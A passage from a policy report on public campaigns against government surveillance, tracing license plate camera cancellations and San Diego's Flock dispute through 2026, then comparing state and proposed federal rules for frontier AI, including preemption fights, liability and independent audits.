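| Robodebt, 2016–2025 | Recipients, volunteers, legal aid lawyers | Court cases, then an election and a royal commission | Cancelled debts, refunds and compensation | Accepted recommendations for an audit body and legal framework |
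| Facial recognition bans, from 2019 | Civil liberties and racial justice groups | Council votes, helped by the 2020 protests | Nothing at first, then limited use in some places | Bans that voters or officials can loosen |
| Oakland's surveillance center, 2013–2018 | Residents and privacy activists | Protest at council meetings | A smaller center at the port | Privacy commission and surveillance ordinance |

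Street protest worked fastest, but on its own it removed only the exam formula. Courts were slower and could bind future governments, although the SyRI ruling left it to campaigners to notice the next bad system and pay for the next case. Inquiries did most to explain what had gone wrong, and the two here led to proposals for permanent supervision, but they came only after officials had harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Australia's election brought in a government that wanted an inquiry, while the Dutch election returned the same prime minister.

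Oakland is the only case in which a local protest led directly to a standing institution before a scandal of that size had occurred. Its campaigners asked for a procedure to cover future purchases, whereas England's pupils wanted their own grades corrected and had no reason to keep organizing once that happened. The demand probably mattered more than the method of protest. But an advisory commission depends on a council willing to listen and on residents who keep attending after the original threat has gone.

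## License plate cameras in 2025 and 2026: removal, replacement or new rules

Unlike Oakland's campaigners, opponents of license plate readers have usually asked for removal first, and since the start of 2025 hundreds of local governments have agreed. Many took the cameras down and did nothing more. Others bought similar cameras from another company, and a few passed rules that will also apply to any future system.

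### Counting the cancellations

The two main counts come from groups that oppose the cameras. The Institute for Justice listed 284 local governments by October 22, 2026. Its list starts in January 2025 and covers every vendor, though nearly all the entries concern Flock. It leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another company. TechSpot (2026) reported that Secure Justice, an Oakland group run by Brian Hofer, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021. Ninety of them did so in August 2026, about four times as many as in July.

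The institute's total is higher mainly because it is more recent. Without the September and October entries, the institute's list would have had at most about 165 places at the end of August, when Secure Justice already had more than 200. The two groups agree closely on the surge, since the institute has 22 entries for July and 86 for August.

Not every entry is a separate decision to remove cameras. Five Wisconsin governments are listed because they issued one joint statement after learning that their data had gone out of state. Newburgh, New York, and Newport, Kentucky, each appear twice. Oceana County, Michigan, ended a 90-day trial after a week. Asheville canceled its contract, but other agencies' cameras still operate inside the city.

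The great majority of Flock's customers have stayed. Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its products, so even 284 departures would be less than 6 percent. A company spokesperson, Courtney Terlecki, said new city partnerships had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026. She did not give the number of new customers, and "nonrenewals" may not include contracts that cities ended early, which made up 62 of the institute's 86 August entries.

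The losses may matter more regionally than nationally, because police value the system partly for letting them search data from nearby towns. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced in October that the city would not renew its contract, saying the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it.

### San Diego's ten-year argument

San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off a fixed network of license plate readers, and it had shut off a camera network once before. About ten years ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors to measure traffic and parking. The sustainability department had proposed the project, and the police took more than a year to realize that some 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. In 2018 they began using the footage to investigate crimes, including a fatal shooting at a restaurant. The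 footage also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. But residents had agreed to a traffic project, and after protests the city turned the cameras off in 2020. This history is from PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by an immigrant advocacy group that campaigned against the cameras.

That fight created a permanent coalition of opponents and led the San Diego council to unanimously pass the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) ordinance in August 2022. The ordinance, separate from Austin's law of the same name, requires public review of surveillance tools and lets the council renew, change or end its approval of each one every year. A year later the council approved cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights, despite objections from many of the same activists, according to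 Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). In January 2024 it voted 6 to 2 to narrow the ordinance. The majority complained that the law required reviews of harmless items such as key cards for city buildings, Axios (2024) reported.

Tihut Tamrat of the San Diego newspaper Voice & Viewpoint wrote that outside agencies searched data from the city's new license plate readers nearly 13,000 times without authorization between December 29, 2023, and January 17, 2024. In its annual report for 2024, the police department stated that there had been no unauthorized access. Police Chief Scott Wahl acknowledged the searches when a council member asked about them at a December 2025 meeting, and called them "an honest miss". Mayor Todd Gloria blamed a configuration error that had let in agencies within California. But The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches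 and shutoff vote* (2026) lists Border Patrol and ICE among the agencies that searched the data. California law forbids police to share plate data with federal agencies.

In November 2025, San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board asked the city council to stop using license plate readers until the police and Flock had fixed several problems. According to the board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), the police department's logs probably showed only activity inside its own part of Flock's system, so the city had no practical way to confirm whether anyone had reached the data by another route. The board wanted Flock to certify in writing every year that nobody had. Flock had given the city an outside security auditor's report, but it did not cover privacy, and nobody at the city appeared to be reviewing such reports. The arrangement with Flock was an addendum to a contract with Ubicquia, the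 streetlight company. A week after the board's request, a council committee voted unanimously to disregard its advice.

On December 9, 2025, after nearly six hours of discussion and public comment, the full San Diego City Council voted 5–3 to keep the license plate readers. Police credited them with helping in more than 600 investigations, leading to more than 420 arrests and the recovery of 440 stolen vehicles, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). They also cited a 20 percent fall in vehicle theft from 2023 to 2024, although a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of it the readers caused. The council also required contractors to tell the city within 24 hours if they received a federal or out-of-state warrant for the data, and police to audit the system weekly instead of quarterly.

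The next day Council President Joe LaCava, who had voted to keep the readers, and his colleague Kent Lee asked the police to find out what other companies could offer. LaCava and Lee (2025) cited residents' fears about the data after a "significant shift at the federal level" in *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*. Gotta (2026) reported in *Mayor Gloria to sign City Council-passed budget, despite reservations* that the cameras also survived the budget the council passed unanimously in June 2026.

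The majority began to break up in October. Councilmember Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly supported the readers, called for their removal on the grounds that they were causing too much fear in local communities (Murray, 2026, *Councilman Whitburn calls for removal of Flock cameras after repeated support*). On October 21 the council's budget committee voted unanimously to advance a proposal to cancel the contract (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*). The same day, the police announced that officers could no longer choose "other" as the reason for a search (Hargrove and Balc, 2026, *San Diego police will no longer use "other" as reason for searching*). The department had been using the readers for more than two years by then.

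The program lost two more supporters because of a story that the news site Voice of San Diego published on November 12. In 2025 the department's internal affairs unit had investigated an officer suspected of a sexual relationship with a woman he had met on a domestic violence call. Investigators had the plate data searched for both his car and hers to see whether the two had been near each other. The search found nothing, but location data later placed his patrol car at her home. The department itself had approved the use that caused the scandal, since its investigators requested the search for her plate. The opening of NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) suggests instead that an officer may have misused the cameras to track her.

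The department argued that its policy did not limit license plate readers to criminal cases, and said that internal affairs had used them in six investigations of alleged misconduct. McWhinney (2026), in *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim*, reported that some people saw a clear violation of the city's policy. The police union also demanded an end to such searches in non-criminal investigations, and later told its members that the city had agreed. The city's written rules had left unclear whether the police could look up the movements of a woman who had called them for help.

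In December, Councilmember Raul Campillo had called removing the readers short-sighted and praised the city's policy as one of the strongest. He now withdrew his support and demanded an audit. According to La Prensa San Diego's *Campillo Withdraws Support for SDPD Flock Cameras* (2026), he became the sixth opponent on the nine-member council, giving opponents enough votes to override a veto. Councilmember Marni von Wilpert also changed sides, and LaCava moved the annual review forward from December.

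On November 16 the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end its authorization for the readers. It then voted 5–2 to end the streetlight cameras, but renewed dozens of other police surveillance tools. Gloria did not veto either decision. By noon the next day, only two administrators could still use the system, and the city was working with Flock to erase everything that police had not saved as evidence. Ubicquia agreed to remove the cameras at no cost.

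The ordinance did not prevent any of the problems. The police left the unauthorized searches out of a report that the law required, and the council dismissed its own advisers' warning. But the annual review forced the council to vote on the readers again, as Homayra Yusufi of PANA had expected. After losing in December, she said that the next report would give opponents "another bite at the apple". The ordinance remains in force, so the police would need the council's public approval to bring the readers back.

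San Diego's drivers are still subject to plate readers. When the council voted in December 2025, the county sheriff and several neighboring cities were keeping plate data for a year, and Escondido for two.

### What other cities put in place

The institute's database excludes cities that changed vendors or kept their cameras under tighter limits, so it is a poor guide to whether cancellation leads to new rules. The places below had a wider range of outcomes.

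| City | What happened to the cameras | What controls any later system |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego | Shut off, November 2026 | A surveillance ordinance with annual council review |
| El Paso | Shut off, September 2026 | A ban on new cameras without council approval |
| Austin | Contract ended, June 2025; the mayor wants readers again | A surveillance law passed eight months later |
| Denver | Axon replaced Flock | New limits on the program |
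| Reno | Axon replaced Flock | An eight-year contract |
| Los Angeles | Talks with Flock over a new contract; Axon pilot delayed | Public input and a police commission vote |
| San Jose | Kept, March 2026 | A narrower program |

El Paso went further than most cities that canceled. Its council voted unanimously to shut down all 150 cameras and barred city officials from installing any more without the council's approval. The rule makes any decision to install more cameras public and prevents the police from accepting them on their own through a grant or a free trial, but it does not set conditions for a future system.

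Austin's police kept searching neighboring agencies' data after the city ended its contract, but many nearby towns have since ended their own programs, including Pflugerville, Manor, Hutto, Leander, Bastrop and Lago Vista. Hutto's council explained that partner agencies with access to the data were not bound by its police department's policies. The towns' decisions have partly cut off the access that Austin's council failed to end alone, though the towns were not acting for Austin and could buy cameras again.

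Other cities tried to make removal permanent. Tempe, Arizona, shut off its Flock system in August and said it would not seek another provider. Councilmember Bobby Nichols then proposed an ordinance that would ban police use of plate readers (Adams, 2026, *Tempe councilmember proposes ban on automated license plate readers*). Sedona, Arizona, and Bolivar, Missouri, adopted bans when they canceled. Fort Collins, Colorado, voted 6–1 in June to leave its contract a year early, after months of deliberation over privacy and the company's record (Baker, 2026, *Fort Collins drops Flock surveillance*). The city also began drafting new policies. Only about a dozen of the institute's entries mention a ban, a new policy or a refusal to hire another vendor. The true number is higher, because the summaries are only a line or two long and Austin's omits the law the city passed later.

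### Replacing Flock with Axon

Several cities that rejected Flock turned to Axon, the company that makes Tasers and many police body cameras. Denver's council rejected a Flock contract in 2025, but the mayor kept the cameras running, and the city later moved to Axon with new limits. In October 2026 Reno, Nevada, voted 5 to 2 for an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement with Axon that includes plate readers (Heath, 2026, *Flock is out in Reno*). Fresno's council approved Axon readers in December over residents' objections (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*).

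A change of vendor answers some complaints. A city that thinks Flock misled it about data sharing can hire a company it trusts more and write limits into the new contract that the old one lacked. Cleveland is trying to do this, and its council is due to vote on December 7 on an Axon agreement with new safeguards, according to Lewis (2026), in *Cleveland nears deal for new license plate cameras with guardrails*. But a new vendor doesn't address objections to the data collection itself, and a long contract can make it harder for a future council to change its mind. San Diego's council got a new vote within a year, while Reno's could be tied to Axon until 2034 unless the agreement lets it leave early.

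Some cities also rejected replacement vendors. Englewood, Colorado, canceled Flock and rejected Axon in the same vote. Albany, California, voted against plate readers from Motorola three days before its Flock contract expired.

### Los Angeles and San Jose

The Los Angeles Police Department announced in July 2026 that it would not renew its contract with Flock because the terms gave the company ownership of data collected in the city. The department's chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, wanted "very clear terms about who owns the data", according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). The announcement followed the inspector general's audit, but new terms on data ownership would not correct the hot list errors the audit found.

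The audit and the dispute led the civilian Board of Police Commissioners to decide in July that any new contract for plate readers would need public input and a vote by the board. In October the city council delayed a trial of Axon readers to allow more time to review privacy protections, according to *Los Angeles Delays LAPD License Plate Reader Pilot Program Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). The department was still negotiating with Flock in September, and it also has readers from two other vendors. Los Angeles has therefore gained more control over the next purchase than over the cameras it already has.

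KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026) reports that San Jose kept its network, but that in March 2026 its council unanimously approved changes proposed by the police chief, Paul Joseph, to scale back parts of it. Nearby Mountain View ended its contract, according to the same report. Culver City, next to Los Angeles, also chose to regulate how its police use and share plate data. The Policing Project's *Q&A with Culver City Mayor Freddy Puza on Regulating ALPRs* reports that an unprecedented number of places have recently added such restrictions. Nobody appears to have counted these places, so the published totals of cancellations make removal look more dominant than it is.

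Where the cameras stay, officers may still misuse them. In September San Jose fired an officer who had allegedly used Flock to track a domestic violence victim for her abuser, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*.

### Texas, Florida and Washington

On August 28, 2026, just before the Texas Tribune reported on the insurance fee, Texas Governor Greg Abbott barred state agencies from spending public funds on Flock cameras. The order does not limit who may search the data or how long police may keep it, and towns can still pay for the cameras themselves. But many towns had relied on state grants. Plano disabled its cameras after the order, Hewitt canceled because it had lost state funding, and Stephens County dropped plans to install any.

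On August 31, Florida's transportation department banned all vendors' plate readers from state highways. Police could still put them on local roads, but Panama City, Live Oak and at least four counties ended their contracts after the ban, and several sheriffs stopped using Flock cameras altogether.

Both governors acted without new legislation, so their successors could reverse the restrictions just as quickly. Abbott lost his election in November, and DeSantis is also leaving office. Neither created an auditor or gave drivers new rights over their data.

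In 2026 Washington State's legislature limited how long police may keep plate data and restricted its use, including for immigration enforcement. The law binds towns that keep their cameras and every company that supplies them. Lynnwood and Edmonds, near Seattle, had already ended their contracts over federal access to the data. Mountlake Terrace had ended its contract over public records, after a county judge ruled that Flock's images were subject to the state's disclosure law.

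State enforcement can also lead to cancellations. In Illinois, Evanston and Oak Park ended their contracts after the state investigated illegal data sharing and the system failed to comply with the law.

### Why Republican and Democratic places gave different reasons

Officials in Democratic areas have most often named the federal government as the threat. In San Diego, Whitburn cited the fear the cameras were causing while residents worried about immigration raids. Woodburn, Oregon, canceled after an audit found ICE had gained access to its data. Republican officials, including DeSantis, more often talk about the Constitution, government power in general or the misuse of public money. The sheriff of Wythe County, Virginia, said his office had to protect both public safety and constitutional rights, and Palm Bay, Florida, dropped its funding after what the institute calls a "fierce Fourth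 Amendment backlash".

Part of the difference is legal. California, Illinois and Washington restrict police cooperation with immigration enforcement, so officials there can cite a broken rule when a search is improper. Florida's police are supposed to cooperate with immigration agents, so a sheriff who does can hardly cite the agents' access as a reason to remove the cameras. That sheriff can instead cite the Fourth Amendment, a reason conservative voters respect. Party politics probably matters too, since Democrats have more to gain from criticizing the Trump administration and Republicans from criticizing government surveillance in general.

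The division has exceptions. Dutchtown, a small community in heavily Republican southeastern Missouri, ended its contract in March over concerns that ICE was receiving the data. Elo-Rivera, one of San Diego's most consistent opponents of the cameras, objected in December to "watching everyone, all the time", an objection a conservative sheriff could also make.

### What caused the August surge

The institute gives a short reason for most cancellations. Sorting its 86 August entries by the main reason produces the following table.

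| Main reason in the institute's summary | Entries |
|---|---|
| Residents' objections or loss of public trust | 40 |
| Privacy, data security or outside access | 12 |
| Police misuse or a mistaken alert | 6 |
| Cost | 2 |
| Distrust of Flock | 2 |
| Damaged or stolen cameras | 2 |
| A state order | 2 |
| Another reason, or none | 20 |

These categories are rough. The institute that writes the summaries opposes warrantless use of the cameras, and officials may prefer to give a reason that offends nobody. "Residents objected" describes the pressure on officials but doesn't explain what upset the residents. The table still helps rule out some explanations.

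State action came too late to start the surge in cancellations. Abbott and DeSantis acted in the last four days of August, and the August list names only two governments, Oviedo and Okaloosa County in Florida, as responding to a state order. None of the ten Texas governments on the list cited lost funding. But the state orders helped keep cancellations going in September, when the institute recorded about as many as in August.

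Cost is also a weak explanation, because cameras do not suddenly become expensive in one month. Two August entries give it as the main reason, and three others mention it along with privacy or transparency. Cost probably matters more as a tiebreaker, since officials who face angry residents have less reason to defend a tool they also have to pay for. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut" in September.

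Immigration enforcement does not appear in any of the August summaries. It came up more often earlier in the year, when South Tucson, Lynnwood, Edmonds and Woodburn all cited federal or ICE access. Worries about "data sharing" may include immigration, and the issue did much to build opposition in Democratic cities. But it does not easily explain why the surge also reached rural counties in Arkansas, Idaho and Texas.

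Misuse scandals fit the timing better. Only six August entries cite misuse or errors, but news of abuses elsewhere could have prompted the residents behind the 40 entries in the first row to act. Reporters and lawyers kept finding new cases that summer. Eight officers in DeKalb County, Georgia, misused the system, according to The Record, and a grand jury indicted an officer in Lufkin, Texas, on 100 felony charges. The Institute for Justice published a database of abuses on August 12, and opponents protested outside Flock's annual conference in Atlanta the same month. Some later entries explicitly link local decisions to abuses elsewhere. Sterling, Illinois, canceled in September in response to growing misuse nationwide, and Milwaukee County removed the cameras from its parks over reports of abuse around the country.

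Imitation probably turned that alarm into a surge. Fourteen of the 86 August entries are in Massachusetts, and four are Kentucky suburbs of Cincinnati near Newport, which had ended its own trial in July. Neighboring towns share newspapers, police networks and activists, so the clusters don't prove that one council copied another. But a police chief who drops the cameras makes it easier for the next chief to do the same, and the Wisconsin agencies announced their decisions together.

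Flock's reforms of August 13 did not stop the surge. Barnstable, Massachusetts, voted 7–3 to cancel in September because the new safeguards "fell short". The police chief in Martinsville, Virginia, said he was letting the contract expire because "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system".

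## Who should make the rules: towns, states or a national regulator

A city that loses confidence in its license plate cameras can cancel the contract because it is the customer, but it has no such power over an AI laboratory. A council can refuse to allow a data center, but it cannot demand the results of a model's safety tests, and few cities employ anyone who could interpret them. A national regulator could hire the specialists and hold every company to the same rules. But Pew found that about two-thirds of the public have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI.

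Three states have passed laws written for frontier AI, which Congress has not done. Since the spring of 2025, the White House, Republican leaders in Congress and much of the technology industry have tried to preempt state AI laws.

### Floors and ceilings

A federal law can allow stricter state laws or block them. The federal minimum wage is a floor, which no state can go below but many exceed. A ceiling blocks stricter state laws, even if the federal rule is weak or Congress never writes one.

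Supporters of a federal ceiling on state AI rules argue that a company trains one model and releases it everywhere, so the strictest state ends up setting the rule for the whole country. Voters in Ohio could then be bound by California legislators they cannot vote out. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, describes one bill with such a ceiling as a "national, risk-based framework". Opponents answer that Congress rarely passes technology laws, so a ceiling may keep weak rules in place for years, and that a company can lobby one legislature more easily than fifty.

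A company that sells AI products across the country faces many different state rules. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, on subjects from faked videos to the government's own use of software. The problem is much smaller for frontier AI, where only a few companies have to comply and the state laws resemble one another.

### The moratorium of 2025

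In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and their "political subdivisions", which include cities, from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban also covered "automated decision systems", a term broad enough to include software that scores people to influence an official's decision. Critics feared the ban would cancel city surveillance ordinances, though a court might have let cities keep limiting their own purchases.

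Republican leaders put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. But Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version with exemptions but abandoned it a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

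That margin exaggerates senators' opposition to preemption. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it after the deal with Blackburn collapsed, and he kept working for preemption afterward.

Conservatives who defend states' rights objected that Washington was taking power from the states to benefit companies they already distrusted. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, said she would have voted against the House bill if she had known the clause was in it. Steve Bannon also campaigned against the clause.

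Consumer and child safety groups objected that canceling the state laws would leave nothing in their place, because Congress had passed no general privacy law and no rules for chatbots that talk to children. Safety advocates also objected, because the most serious bills on catastrophic risk were in state legislatures. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year moratorium too blunt.

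These opponents could disagree about what AI rules should say as long as they agreed that states should be able to write them while Congress had not done so. This made the alliance easy to form, but it also gave supporters of preemption a way to divide it. A federal law that protected children well might satisfy Blackburn while overriding the state laws that safety advocates cared about most.

### Executive orders and new bills

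Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill in late 2025. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so Trump used it to create a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and to threaten to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome.

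The order also called for a draft federal law to preempt state AI rules, with exceptions for state laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own purchase and use of AI. Most of what local opponents have won falls under the last two exceptions. Such a law could therefore still let El Paso refuse cameras and Piqua ban data centers, while ending California's power to regulate AI laboratories.

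The White House then became more worried about frontier AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. Trump signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity shortly before Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act on June 4.

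The draft offered federal safety rules in exchange for barring states from regulating the development of models for three years. It would have required the largest developers to plan for risks before releasing a model and to report serious incidents, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It would also have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists training requirements, evaluation standards and release conditions among the powers states would have lost, and notes that they would have kept their consumer protection laws.

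Bullock called the draft the best federal framework on frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption of state laws made it "net-negative as written". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised its focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", ArcaMax reported. Steinhauser's test would allow a strong federal law to preempt state laws, which a strict defender of states' rights would still oppose.

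On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower limits on state law. According to Policy Gradients, which supports the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, while generally leaving states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. But audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure are the areas where states had done the most to regulate frontier AI.

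Proposals for federal law to override state laws kept returning. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined such an override with a duty of care for AI companies. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). On September 29, the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump.

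In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found that by early December none of the three main federal proposals would preempt stronger state laws, which they called a remarkable shift. Trahan has dropped the ceiling on state laws in a revised FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte has not formally joined it, which suggests that it may be hard to keep Republican support without preemption. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto their bills. The sponsors will also have to reintroduce their bills, because the current ones expire with the outgoing Congress.

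### What the state laws require

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted oversight of frontier AI. All three focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to follow the safety plans they publish and to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois followed in 2026.

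The state laws are alike partly because legislators learned from the veto of SB 1047, California's first attempt. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the state bills that followed put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety plans.

This approach requires little public trust, since anyone can read a published plan. But neither California nor New York requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. A company could publish a weak plan, follow it and comply with the law. The maximum penalties are also small, at $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

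States can also use older laws. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida won, it would gain a far stronger power than any of the three frontier laws gives a state.

### The three federal bills

All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block a dangerous model. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

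| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
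| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, so it covers models that safety advocates worry outsiders will never see. CAISI could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. None of the three bills would ban superintelligence, as some safety advocates want. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah's own safeguards. Its main weakness is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures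 would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider very long at the current pace of AI.

The MONITOR Act would require a license for each advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Licensing gives officials the clearest power to block a model and the clearest opportunity to abuse that power. In early 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. People who distrust the government could reasonably ask whether officials would refuse licenses for similar reasons.

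The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. The June draft left out the words "single incident", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so it could have covered many smaller harms that added up. Neither version would help a driver whom police stopped at gunpoint because of a misread license plate.

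Critics doubt that the July bill would produce a capable regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* expects the office to be underpowered and points out that officials could raise the 10^26-calculation threshold but not lower it. If the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a model as capable as one now at the threshold would take about 1.1 × 10^25 calculations, roughly a ninth of the threshold, and the office could not regulate it.

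A regulator needs money as much as legal power. In comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a required check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. A regulator that cannot keep up would have to delay releases or approve some without a proper check, and either would damage public confidence.

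### Liability

Some designs rely on public trust in a court, a document or a rival official instead of one agency. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, even if no regulator acted beforehand. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In October a House Democrat released a separate draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

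Liability works best when the company can afford the damages, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). If an accident has probability *p* and would cause harm *H*, society's expected loss is *pH*. A company with assets *A* expects to pay only *p* × min(*H*, *A*), because it can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $200 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, society's expected loss is $10 billion but the company's is $2 billion, so the company has no financial reason to spend $5 billion on preventing the disaster.

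Liability is better suited to disputes over cameras than to fears of catastrophe, because a vendor can easily afford the damages for a wrongful traffic stop but might not be able to cover those from a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability for severe harms an essential backstop to other duties, but says the framework it reviewed stated it only as a principle. Lawmakers would still have to decide what a careful developer should have done and how a victim could prove that the model caused the harm.

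Fines have a similar problem of scale. The July FRONTIER Act set a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million a year for one continuing violation. That is about 73 percent of yearly revenue for a company just above $500 million, the threshold the June draft used to define a large developer. For a company with a hundred times that revenue, it is less than 1 percent.

### The right to sue

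A right to sue can also let people enforce a rule without having to prove a financial loss. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, for example, lets people sue a company that collects their faceprints or fingerprints without consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. In 2022 Clearview AI, whose software searches billions of face photographs, settled another by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide.

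Critics say such laws mainly reward lawyers and punish technical mistakes, and Illinois reduced the potential damages in 2024. The Illinois law also exempts government contractors, so it would do little about a company that runs cameras for the police. Oakland's surveillance ordinance partly addresses this by letting residents sue the city.

The July FRONTIER Act gave enforcement to the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Residents would have to persuade one of these officials to act. But the arrangement suits a public whose trust in Washington changes with the president. Most states elect their attorneys general, and some always belong to the party out of power, so a friendly administration could not protect a company in every state.

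### Public registers and published audits

A public register, such as the Dutch government's, lists the systems in use, who runs them and why. It helps residents find a system early enough to object. But governments tend to hide the systems that worry people most. The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but puts those for policing, migration and border control in a section the public cannot see.

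The July FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, which is the closest the act comes to a register entry. The report would describe the model's abilities, intended uses and risks, but companies could redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally, but they would send those reports to the government instead of publishing them. The public might therefore learn least about the models that safety advocates consider most dangerous.

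Published audits would show whether a company kept its promises. The July bill would require the largest developers to undergo ongoing assessments by independent verification organizations, which BillTrack50 describes as licensed bodies that check whether a company's safety plan adequately reduces catastrophic risk. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this model, argues that fixed rules go out of date and that a competitive market of verifiers would adapt. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he says the verifiers must be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The June draft would have weakened that accountability by shielding the verifiers from liability, as IAPP reported.

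### Who pays the inspector

Inspectors have a reason to overlook problems if they depend on the company they inspect, and they may have a reason to find whatever a minister wants if they depend on that minister. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let AI laboratories pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The evaluators would still depend on the laboratory, because it could hire someone else next time.

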